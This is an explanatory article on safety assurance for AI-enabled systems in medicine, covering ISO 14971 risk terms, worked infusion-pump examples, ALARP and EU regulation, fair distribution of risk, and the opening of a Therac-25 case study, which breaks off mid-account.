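# Safety assurance of AI-enabled autonomous systems in medicine and other high-risk settings

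## What harm, hazard, risk and safety mean

Safety assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It developed in aviation, nuclear power and defence after the Second World War, and medical device makers have had their own version since the 1990s. Its newest subject is the AI-enabled autonomous system, which makes and carries out some decisions without a person approving each one. Such a system has at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These systems, and others that only advise a clinician, now read scans, recommend treatment, renew prescriptions and drive cars.

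Whoever assures the safety of an AI-enabled autonomous system has to work out how it could hurt somebody, how often and how badly, and then show that the safeguards work. Some risk nearly always remains, and somebody has to decide whether patients or road users may be exposed to it. Engineers have exact terms for each of these steps, with narrower meanings than in everyday use.

### From hazard to harm

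In medicine, most of the terms come from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The current edition covers software as a medical device (ISO, 2019), so the terms apply to a diagnostic algorithm as much as to a scalpel. Shortly before that edition came out, Van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group behind it, listed the main definitions in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. The table gives them in slightly shortened form and adds assurance, a term from safety engineering more widely. The last column applies each term to an infusion pump, the bedside machine that pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate. The pump and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

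| Term | Meaning | In the imaginary pump |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | The patient's breathing slows so far that staff must intervene |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A drug delivered too fast |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard | The pump runs above the prescribed rate with a patient on the line |
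| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | One such breathing emergency in every 200,000 infusions |
| Risk control | A measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe | A clamp that stops excess flow; an alarm |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after risk control | The emergencies that still happen with clamp and alarm in place |
| Assurance | Justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a claim is true | Test results and ward records that support the figure claimed |

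The terms form a chain. A nurse types 100 where the prescription has 10, or a worn valve lets the fluid run freely. With a patient on the line, either event produces a hazardous situation. Harm may still not follow, because some patients tolerate the dose and sometimes a nurse notices in time. Van Vroonhoven therefore splits the probability of harm in two: P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose the pump runs too fast in 1 infusion out of 10,000, and 1 in 20 of those patients comes to harm:

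P = P1 × P2 = 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 1/200,000

If hospitals give 2 million infusions a year with this pump, they should expect about 10 harmed patients a year.

The split is useful because some controls reduce P1 and others reduce P2. A clamp that cuts P1 to 1 in 100,000 lowers the yearly figure from 10 to 1. An alarm does not change P1, but if it brings a nurse quickly enough to cut P2 to 1 in 50, the figure falls to 4. With both, it falls to 0.4, or two patients in five years, provided the alarm works as well on overdoses that get past the clamp as on the rest, which should not be assumed. ISO's order of preference puts designs that eliminate the hazardous situation first, then clamps and alarms, then warnings and training. Manufacturers must also check whether a control creates a new risk. For example, a clamp that closes by mistake cuts off a drug the patient may need.

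Engineers turn each control into a safety requirement, which is a testable condition. For example, the clamp must close within two seconds once the flow exceeds the set rate by 10%.

The calculation leaves out severity, the other half of risk, so it gives the same result for ten cases of nausea as for ten deaths. Severity has to be assessed separately, and van Vroonhoven advises against considering only the worst case, because a milder harm may be common enough to be the greater risk. He also wants manufacturers to assess all the remaining risks together, since several small ones can add up to a large one.

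The boundaries between hazard, sequence of events, hazardous situation and harm are partly a matter of convention. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) teaches these terms with an example from driving. Heavy traffic is the hazard, tiredness and short gaps between cars are the sequence of events, and a distracted driver running into the car in front is the hazardous situation. The short gap could equally be classed as the hazardous situation, with the collision as the beginning of harm.

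Deciding what counts as the hazard is harder for software that only gives information. Consultants at the Johner Institute, who advise device makers, say that a wrong number on a screen injures nobody directly and is one link in a chain of causes. But Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, gives an error of information as an example of a hazard: misreading a "slow down" sign in fog. A team that builds a dose-recommending AI can follow either usage, but its analysis must include how a wrong recommendation could lead to a wrong dose, given that a clinician might catch the error.

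Writers on AI often confuse harms with the conditions that lead to them. In an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers at AIAAIC, a project that catalogues AI incidents, report that a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. An inadequate fail-safe causes harm only when something else goes wrong, so in ISO's terms it is a poor risk control.

### Why a reliable or accurate system may be unsafe

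A drug pump can be reliable without being safe. It is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, but its safety depends on what happens to the patient. If the specification sets no upper dose limit and someone enters 100 instead of 10, a reliable pump will deliver ten times the prescribed dose without any part failing. A pump that shuts itself off at the slightest sign of a problem is much less reliable, but probably safer for delivering a painkiller. If the drug is maintaining the patient's blood pressure, the same shut-off could kill the patient.

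Accuracy has a similar gap, because it doesn't reflect how large the errors are. Two dose-recommending programs that each get 99 answers in 100 right are equally accurate, even if one's errors are a few per cent of the dose and the other's are wrong by a factor of ten. Habli criticises the literature on AI for focusing on overall performance, often with clinicians' past results as the main benchmark, although those results may be a poor guide to new situations.

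Intent separates safety from security. Habli classes unintended harm as an accident or incident, and malicious harm as a security event. Medicine also involves intended harm that is not malicious, such as a surgeon's incision, which the expected benefit may justify. Safety and security overlap in practice, because a hacker who speeds up an infusion pump and a nurse who mistypes its rate put the patient in the same hazardous situation. Van Vroonhoven notes that sabotage usually falls outside a manufacturer's risk management, but that hacking is foreseeable enough that it may belong within it.

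Engineers therefore treat safety as a property of the whole system in use. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) call it an emergent property because it comes from how the parts work together and with their surroundings, so making each part safe is not enough. The pump's risk, for example, depends on where it is used. On an intensive care ward, where a nurse is seldom far away, P2 might be the 1 in 20 assumed above. If patients who live alone use the same pump at home, P2 might be 1 in 4. Over 2 million infusions, the expected number of harmed patients would then rise from 10 to 50, with no change to the pump's hardware or software.

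The surroundings of a learned component include some things that a pump designer seldom has to consider. Habli lists the other software and hardware it works with, the physical environment, the people who use it, and the social setting, such as a hospital that relies on the technology because it is short of staff. He adds that the context also includes biases in the training data, which remain in the system wherever it is used. Whether an algorithm is safe therefore depends on where it is used, for whom and by whom.

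### A definition of AI safety

Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This adds the harm and its cause to the ISO 14971 definition of safety, which is freedom from unacceptable risk. Philip Koopman and William Widen have proposed a different definition for driverless cars, but Habli's is close to what most safety engineers mean. Each part of his definition raises its own difficulty.

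Defining safety as "freedom from" something describes it by what is absent. Habli suggests using "protection from" alongside it, to draw attention to the constant technical and social adjustment that keeps a system safe as circumstances change.

The word "unacceptable" in the definition of safety requires a judgment that no measurement can replace. Somebody has to state to whom the risk is acceptable, in view of what other considerations, and by what criterion. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust such as regulators, to take part in that judgment. Under this definition, the same machine can be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another where people have good reason to accept less risk, which is a reason to record who accepted it.

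"Risk" has its usual technical sense of likelihood combined with severity, but Habli argues that it is not an objective quantity, because it depends too much on factors such as where the training data came from and how people will use the tool. He thinks that analysing each hazard is hard but feasible for an AI with one specific purpose. It is far harder for a general-purpose model, which is built without one fixed application. The developers often avoid naming a purpose, and a hospital that has a specific purpose in mind usually lacks the access to the model and its data needed to estimate the likelihood of harm.

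"Caused by" covers both direct causes, such as software that steers a car, and indirect ones, such as software that advises a doctor, who then acts on the advice. A bad recommendation may originate much earlier in the chain of causes. Habli gives the example of unsafe medication advice that can be traced to marketing material in a model's training data. Backup and monitoring functions also matter, since they can keep an AI failure from becoming a failure of the whole system.

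AI makes a system's safety harder to assure for two reasons. The first is under-specificity, the gap between what people want from a system and the concrete specification that developers work from. An engineer can write down exactly when a clamp must close, but nobody has an equally exact definition of recognising a deteriorating patient, so developers have less to test against. The second is opacity. Often nobody can explain how a model arrived at an output, which makes it hard to trace a fault or hold anyone accountable for it.

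Habli adds that freedom from unacceptable risk is almost never certain, so anyone who claims it should state how confident they are and why. Engineers often do this in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

### Chance and ignorance

Two different things can make a risk figure uncertain. One is chance. Even if the pump's true risk were exactly 1 in 200,000, hospitals would not see exactly 10 harmed patients every year. If the cases are independent, the count would fall between 4 and 17 in more than 19 years out of 20. A year with 14 would be normal, and further study would not remove this variation. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty.

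The other is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. Perhaps the true figure was never 1 in 200,000, because nobody tested the pump on newborns or because the nurses in the trial knew someone was watching. More knowledge would reduce this uncertainty, but people have to know what they are missing before they can look for it.

Habli considers lack of knowledge particularly significant for AI, including lack of knowledge about how a system works, what it will output and how it will affect its surroundings. If a model diagnoses rare diseases badly, for example, this is often because little is known about them and there are few cases to learn from.

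This matters more for a learned component than for a valve. Suppose engineers want to show that the pump runs too fast in no more than 1 infusion in 10,000. By a standard statistical rule, about 30,000 test infusions without a single overspeed would support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, provided that future infusions resemble the tested ones. For a valve, engineers have evidence beyond the test to support that assumption, because they know how metal wears and can say which temperatures or fluids would change the result.

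Little besides test results supports predictions about how a learned component will behave in new conditions. If a program has chosen the right dose 30,000 times at one hospital, no theory of its inner workings can predict whether it will do so at the next, where patients are older and the laboratory reports its results in another format. Another 30,000 tests at the first hospital would narrow the statistical margin but would not answer this question. Habli mentions the well-known case of stickers on a stop sign, which a human driver ignores but which can make an image classifier misread the sign. A large test set with no stickers in it would not reveal the problem.

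### Which harms count

People in the field agree that a fatal overdose is a safety matter, but they disagree about whether non-physical harms and harms to groups and institutions are too.

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the medical device standard, dropped the word "physical" from its definition of harm. The older definition, which the Chinese standard *YYT0316 2008* (2008) reproduces, begins "physical injury or damage to the health of people". The trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021) interprets the change as extending harm to the loss of medical and personal information through data breaches.

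In AI, the word "safety" has come to cover much more. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compare its use with the safety engineer's traditional list of harms, which is damage to health, property and the environment. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how the meanings of words like "bullying" and "trauma" broaden. "Safety" now covers new kinds of harm, such as biased hiring software, damage to democracy and human extinction, as well as milder harms, such as anxiety that a chatbot or social media feed may contribute to. Fearnley and Habli explicitly decline to say whether this is progress. They think that a word which covers everything becomes useless in practice, but that a strictly traditional definition would miss real damage.

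Fearnley and colleagues, an overlapping York group, argue for limiting the harms that safety covers. Their draft of January 2025 would include psychological harm but exclude systemic harm, meaning broad damage to communities and social structures. Their best argument is that systemic harms don't suit the methods of safety engineers, who identify hazards, estimate likelihoods and check controls. Systemic harms build up over years and depend partly on politics, culture and the economy, so nobody can find them by testing a model's outputs or credibly estimate their probability. If a safety assessment had to cover them, it would contain a section that no one could complete honestly.

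They argue that psychological harm is more tractable. Health services already collect data on it and have tools to assess it, and the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". To show how it might fit into the method, they draw a standard engineering diagram with toxic chatbot output in the middle, causes and preventive measures on one side, and consequences and responses on the other. The diagram shows that psychological harm has a place in the method, but it leaves out the probabilities, which are the hard part.

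Fearnley and colleagues give a stronger clinical example in Dora, an automated voice assistant that holds routine consultations with patients by telephone. Researchers who studied its use in the NHS saw clear benefits but also foresaw a possible harm. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out faster. Fearnley and colleagues connect this with research that links burnout to poorer patient care. The researchers did not measure this risk, but it shows how psychological harm to clinicians could lead to physical harm to patients even when every component works.

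The same reasoning casts doubt on the distinction they draw. They count racial bias in access to healthcare as a systemic harm. Yet if a triage program underrates the symptoms of one group, some of those patients get treatment too late, which is physical harm even by the oldest definition. They also cite environmental damage, which safety engineers learned to assess with help from outside experts. That harm is also slow and diffuse, so the precedent suggests that methods can be extended to a new kind of harm. Habli and McDermid (2024) had asked in *AI Safety* whether the safety-critical community can realistically take on such intangible harms.

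The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI. They object both to reserving the term for future catastrophes and to treating the field as a branch of engineering. Their best argument is that different harms can have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so it makes little sense to give the two problems to separate communities. And a field that ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent should prevent more harm than one that rules some projects out in advance.

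That last step needs more support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare an ideal wide field, which always ranks its projects well, with narrower fields that are at a disadvantage by definition. A real field with a very wide remit might rank its projects badly or spread its few specialists too thin. Their argument works much better for organising research than for assessing one product, and Fearnley and colleagues are mostly concerned with assessment. Separating these two jobs resolves much of the disagreement. A university or a funder can reasonably take the wide view, while the team assessing a pump keeps to harms for which it can produce evidence and says which ones it has left to others.

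The choice of which harms to include still affects who does safety work and what an assessment covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that AI laboratories merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders support work that makes no claim to avert catastrophe. Fearnley and colleagues would include mental health professionals in safety assessment and leave the wider harms to AI ethics. Under the traditional list of harms, an assessment of Dora would cover missed symptoms and wrong advice. If psychological harm were included, it would also cover the clinicians' workload, and under the widest definition it would cover whether some groups of patients get a worse service from automated telephone calls.

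Lawmakers face the same choice. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, then a California bill. The Blueprint's idea of safety includes protection from discrimination, while SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other, and its developer could call it safe in both cases. Fearnley and Habli ask researchers and policymakers to state which conception of safety they are using. In a safety assessment, that would mean listing the harms considered and giving a reason for each one left out.

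## When a remaining risk counts as acceptable

After a team has chosen which harms to consider and put its risk controls in place, someone must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Regulators, courts and manufacturers use several criteria to decide this, and the same machine can meet one and fail another.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), described three basic types of criterion for judging risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An equity-based criterion starts from everyone's right to a certain level of protection, and usually sets an upper limit on any individual's risk. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art safeguards whatever the circumstances. HSE thinks each has faults when regulators rely on it alone, and the British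 system combines all three. An upper limit can lead assessors to make worst-case assumptions, while comparing costs with harm prevented puts no limit on anyone's risk. A strict technology rule would require furniture manufacturers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The meaning of this duty comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safeguard only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. HSE interprets this as a bias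 towards safety, so an employer must still fit a safeguard even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk.

A lot depends on this one judgment. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article for safety professionals, notes that Edwards was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act under which HSE prosecutes employers. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on the phrase, and that the courts ultimately decide whether an employer has complied.

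In everyday cases, inspectors compare what the employer does with accepted good practice, and nobody calculates risk against cost. Inspectors assume that whoever established the practice has already weighed the two. Where no such practice exists, as is usual with a new kind of AI, employers have to weigh risk against cost themselves. They may not argue that they cannot afford a measure, because HSE ignores a firm's size and finances when it judges what is reasonable.

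Above and below the region where this weighing applies, HSE has drawn limits. They concern one person's risk of death in a year:

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers, except fairly exceptional groups |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public who bear the risk "in the wider interest of society" |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable for both |

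A risk between the upper and lower limits is tolerable if the employer has made it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time. HSE calls the figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In construction, one of the more dangerous industries, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in the year to spring 2000, far below the upper limit of 1 in 1,000.

The limits are poorly suited to patients. HSE derived the upper limits from its work on nuclear power stations, whose neighbours are mostly healthy and gain little from living near a reactor. A patient in intensive care may have a 1 in 10 chance of dying within weeks, whichever device is used. A device that adds a 1 in 5,000 risk of death but removes a 1 in 50 risk would exceed the limit for the public, although any sensible patient would want it.

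### How much a safeguard may cost

The following figures are invented, to illustrate the effect of the word "gross". Suppose a hospital group can buy a control for its infusion pumps that would prevent 0.2 deaths over its working life, so that five such groups could expect to prevent one death between them. Suppose also that each prevented death is worth £2 million. The benefit is then

0.2 × £2,000,000 = £400,000

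The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* defends putting a price on a death, which many people dislike. It argues that departments that use the same values are less likely to spend heavily on one danger and neglect another.

If the control costs £200,000, the hospital group has to buy it, because the cost is only half the benefit. If it costs £1 million, or 2.5 times the benefit, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under ALARP the group may refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

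HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses this as a disproportion factor, the highest ratio of cost to benefit that an employer must bear. With a factor of 2, the hospital group must spend up to £800,000, so it may refuse the £1 million control. A factor of 3 raises the limit to £1.2 million, and the group must buy the control. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor, but says that it starts from 1 and rises with the risk, and that the employer must justify the one it uses. In a worked example of a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people, HSE calls a factor above 10 "unlikely".

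That example also shows that, under such a calculation, a company may have to spend little to prevent a rare disaster. The explosion has a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, and the plant will run for 25 years. Preventing the explosion is worth only £9,283 at 2003 values, including injuries, so even with a factor of 10 the company does not have to spend more than about £93,000.

The estimate of 0.2 deaths prevented may be wrong. HSE warns that the inputs to these analyses can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the control would prevent 0.6 deaths, the benefit is £1.2 million, which exceeds even the expensive version's £1 million cost. If it would prevent only a third of the estimate, the benefit is about £133,000 and the £1 million cost is 7.5 times as much. HSE therefore gives little weight to a refusal when the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the permitted ratio by less than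 the uncertainty in the figures. Even if the permitted ratio were 2, the hospital group would have a weak case for refusing, because its ratio of 2.5 is only slightly higher. With a learned component, the number of deaths prevented is often the least certain figure because, as explained earlier, the component's behaviour in new places is hard to predict.

HSE also bars employers from using a favourable calculation to justify an intolerable risk, evidently poor engineering, or a departure from good practice without an alternative that is clearly at least as effective. Where several options pass the test, the employer must take the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

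### As far as possible, or no worse than before

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sets a duty that sounds stricter, requiring manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a paper on quality management for medical AI, highlights this wording. The requirement does not mention cost, so a pump manufacturer could not cite the ratio of 2.5 as its reason for leaving out the £1 million control. It could, however, leave out a control that would make patients worse off, such as an alarm so sensitive that nurses start to ignore it.

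Read literally, the duty has no end, since a manufacturer can nearly always run another test or add another check. In practice, manufacturers use the state of the art as their benchmark, which is close to HSE's technology-based criterion. Doing everything possible does not by itself make the remaining risk acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. Even if their designers have used every available method to keep them in line with human values, society may still have good reason to reject the remaining risk.

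Another criterion accepts a new system if it is no worse than the one it replaces. French railway engineers use a version of this. The FDA clears many medical devices on evidence that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the promise that a driverless car will be safer than a human driver relies on a similar comparison. People can apply this criterion without putting a monetary value on a life or agreeing on a tolerable probability of death. Rejecting a system that is better than the current one also harms people, because the current one continues to injure or kill people whom the new one would have spared.

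However, applying the "no worse" criterion requires choosing a baseline. An AI that reads scans could be compared with the best specialist, the department's average or a tired junior doctor on a night shift. Habli's doubts about using clinicians' past results as a benchmark apply here, since those results came from particular patients and working conditions. The criterion also lets a manufacturer stop reducing risk too early. For example, a new pump that is as safe as the old one meets the criterion without a cheap alarm that would halve the deaths it causes, even though ALARP would require the alarm.

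In medicine, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefit to the patient. Oncologists give drugs that they could not justify giving to a healthy person, because the cancer is more dangerous than the treatment. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how ill the patient is and what else is available, and it can fall as soon as a safer treatment arrives. ISO 14971, as quoted by Elia and colleagues, defines benefit to include a "positive impact on patient management or public health" as well as on an individual's health, so the people who benefit may not be the people at risk.

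### The steps of ISO 14971

ISO 14971 turns these ideas into a procedure. A manufacturer might apply it to a program that monitors the vital signs of everyone on a hospital ward and ranks the patients by how likely they are to deteriorate, so that nurses check the highest-ranked first. Before the analysis begins, the manufacturer writes the criteria for acceptable risk into a risk management plan, which makes them harder to change once the results are in.

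1. The team describes the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. The program is meant to add to the nurses' rounds, but a short-staffed hospital might use it to replace them.
2. It identifies hazards and hazardous situations. A wrong ranking is a hazard, and the situation becomes hazardous when nurses rely on it and leave a deteriorating patient unchecked.
3. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm that could follow from each situation.
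4. It compares each risk with the criteria in the plan, to see which ones need reducing.
5. It chooses controls, puts them in place and verifies that they work. One might be an alert whenever any patient has gone four hours without a check, whatever their rank.
6. It evaluates the risk that remains from each hazard and looks for new risks that the controls have introduced. If too much is left, it returns to step 5.
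7. If a risk still fails the criteria and further control is not practicable, the team may weigh it against the benefits of the intended use. If the benefits do not outweigh it, the manufacturer has to change the device or its intended use, or give it up.
8. Finally, the team judges the overall residual risk, taking everything that remains together and weighing it against the benefits.

After release, the manufacturer collects information from hospitals and reopens the analysis if an estimate turns out to be wrong.

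The standard contains no figures for acceptable risk, so two manufacturers can follow every step and still accept different levels of risk. The final judgement is particularly hard to calculate because the harms have no common unit. A team may have to compare three missed deteriorations with hundreds of needless night-time checks on people trying to sleep.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar procedure for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 9(5), a provider, usually the company that develops the system, must take measures to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must add suitable controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information and, where appropriate,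 the training they need. When choosing these measures, it must consider what those users can be expected to know and where they will probably use the system.

Article 9 goes beyond ISO 14971 by covering risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as well as risks to health and safety. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. However, Article 9 is narrower than ISO 14971 in that it covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. It would largely exclude risks created by a hospital's decision to cut its night staff after buying the ward program.

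Article 9(5) sets no numerical limit and does not specify who decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider decides first. For most medical AI, a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies devices) then reviews the provider's work.

Most medical devices do not yet have to comply. The EU moved their deadline from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL. The later deadline applies to devices that need a notified body's assessment and either are AI systems or use one as a safety component. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* notes that some medical software may instead come under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients. The deadline for uses on that list is 2 December 2027.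 The Omnibus also clarified the scope of a grace period for systems already on the market, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

Device makers had hoped for more than a delay, and in March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move the device regulations to a part of the AI Act under which most of its high-risk rules would not have applied to devices directly. The final text did not include this change, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* concludes that manufacturers must follow the AI Act and the MDR in parallel. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) complained that industrial AI had received an exemption but medical devices had not.

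Two further changes could alter what Article 9(5) requires of a device. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) describes a clause in the Omnibus that limits particular AI Act requirements where the MDR already protects people equally well or better. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to work out the details. Since the MDR requires risk management, Article 9 is a plausible candidate for such limits.

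The other change would come from a reform of the MDR itself, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee voted by 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove duplicated requirements for AI devices and have the Commission write tailored rules (Calea Europeană, *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). The committee expected the full Parliament to vote later that month and negotiations with member states to follow. In September, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies, the TÜV-Verband, had warned against using the reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Under the law at the time of the committee's vote, Article 9(5) would bind most AI medical devices from 2 August 2028, but manufacturers could not yet be sure what it would add to their existing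 duties.

### Who benefits and who bears the risk

A system that lowers the total risk but makes some people worse off can meet any of these criteria. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the ward program was trained mainly on the records of patients in group A and works less well for those in group B. Before the hospitals bought it, nurses missed a deterioration in 1 of every 1,000 patients in each group.

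| | Patients a year | Missed before | Missed with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16,000 | 16 | 6 |
| Group B | 4,000 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 20,000 | 20 | 12 |

The total risk has fallen by 40 per cent, so the program is better than what it replaced and its benefits exceed its risks. But the risk to group B has risen by half, because the nurses now spend more of their time with patients from group A.

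The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up risks and benefits across people. He argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that a benefit to one person does not simply cancel a risk to another. On his view, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Group B might accept the ward program if its members gained as much from other things the hospital does. This is hard to check because the hospital would have to decide which other benefits count and over how many years.

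Habli wants the safety argument to address how benefits and risks are distributed. He describes a form of assurance case whose top claim is that benefits, tolerable residual risks and limits on people's autonomy are equitably distributed among everyone affected. Whoever writes the case has to list who benefits and who bears the risk, remove problematic combinations of these roles, and show that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. An obvious combination to look for is a group that bears risk but receives no benefit.

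HSE's rules only partly address the objection. When a safeguard moves risk from the same hazard onto other people, HSE tells employers to subtract the added risk from the benefit. Its example is a ventilation system that blows fumes out of a workshop and towards the public. On the ward, this would mean subtracting the two extra missed cases in group B from the ten fewer in group A, and the program would pass.

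But HSE also tells employers to assess the risk to several hypothetical people, including the one most exposed, and assessing the risk to a hypothetical patient from group B would reveal the problem. HSE sometimes acts even when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable limit. HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants, many of them young, faced a much higher risk than average.

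People who never use a system can also bear its risks. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) discusses an example from Koopman and Widen, in which robotaxis obstruct fire engines and ambulances. This endangers people who are waiting for help and may never have ridden in a robotaxi. Koopman and Widen conclude that safety means satisfying a set of constraints, of which low total risk is only one. For the ward program, a constraint might be that no group ends up at greater risk than before.

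Such a constraint is difficult to verify. Even if the risk to group B had not changed, the hospitals would count six or more missed cases in about one year out of five by chance. They would need several years of data, or many more hospitals, to tell a real increase from chance variation. The more groups they compare, the more often one of them will look worse by chance. It is sensible to decide in advance which groups have a plausible reason to fare badly, for example because the training data contained few of them. Finding such a group may also suggest an untried control, such as collecting more of its records or keeping its old schedule of checks.

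### Consent, and accepting a risk for others

A natural reply to the fairness objection is that patients consent individually. Before an operation, a surgeon explains the risks and likely benefits, and the patient decides. The patient who bears the risk also chooses it and hopes to benefit from it, so nobody has traded one person's safety for another's. The same reasoning can apply to AI that affects one patient at a time. A doctor can tell a patient that a program recommended their drug dose, and the patient can ask for a decision made without it.

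Consent does much less to make the ward program's risk acceptable. Some patients are unconscious or confused. Alert patients could ask the hospital to leave them out of the ranking, but it would still affect them, because the nurses would still go first to the patients it ranked highest. Refusing might even leave them with less attention than before. The hospital also may not know how well the program works for people like them, and they would need that information to give informed consent. A signed admission form would show that they agreed to treatment, but it would hardly show that they accepted this risk.

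This does not mean that hospitals may never use such a program. They already impose shared risks without asking each patient, for instance when they decide how many nurses work at night or which monitors to buy. But the justification has to rest on the fairness of the arrangement and the authority of whoever approved it, rather than on individual choice.

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer's senior management sets the policy for establishing the criteria for acceptable risk. Managers know the product best, but they also profit from its sale. AI companies that set risk thresholds for their own most capable models have the same conflict of interest. A hospital knows its patients and staffing but seldom has the data to check the manufacturer's estimates. Regulators are more independent, and a legislature can let them permit experiments, as Utah did with its regulatory sandbox for AI prescription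 renewals.

Britain has sometimes asked elected politicians whether a risk is acceptable. Parliament discussed reports on the danger that industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, posed to people living nearby, and after improvements ministers deemed the risk just tolerable. HSE used that judgment to set its limit for industrial disasters, under which an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's limits for nuclear power also originated in a public inquiry. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

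Parliament cannot debate every ward program, so people with less of a mandate will make most decisions. Van Lier and colleagues treat the choice of a legitimate authority as an unsolved problem when it is impractical for everyone to take part, because whoever chooses may not represent all views. They propose that a residual risk is acceptable only if it is limited and justified and its assessment stays open to change. For the ward program, the participation that Habli asks for could mean a hospital board that includes patients, sees group B's results separately and can switch the program off.

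## Therac-25 and a mammography robot: hazards without a broken part

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine sold by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients in the US and Canada massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died from the effects. The machine contained no AI, but its accidents are directly relevant to AI-enabled systems because no part had broken in the cases that were explained.

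Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents, so outsiders know little about how AECL wrote and tested the software.

### A typing correction at Tyler

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target that turned it into X-rays. A filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their strength. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main hazard was the stronger beam coming on with the turntable in the wrong position.

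On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth electron treatment, on his upper back. His prescribed dose was 180 rads. The rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is around 200 rads. The operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients received X-ray treatment. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to confirm the other entries. The screen showed "beam ready", and she switched the beam on.

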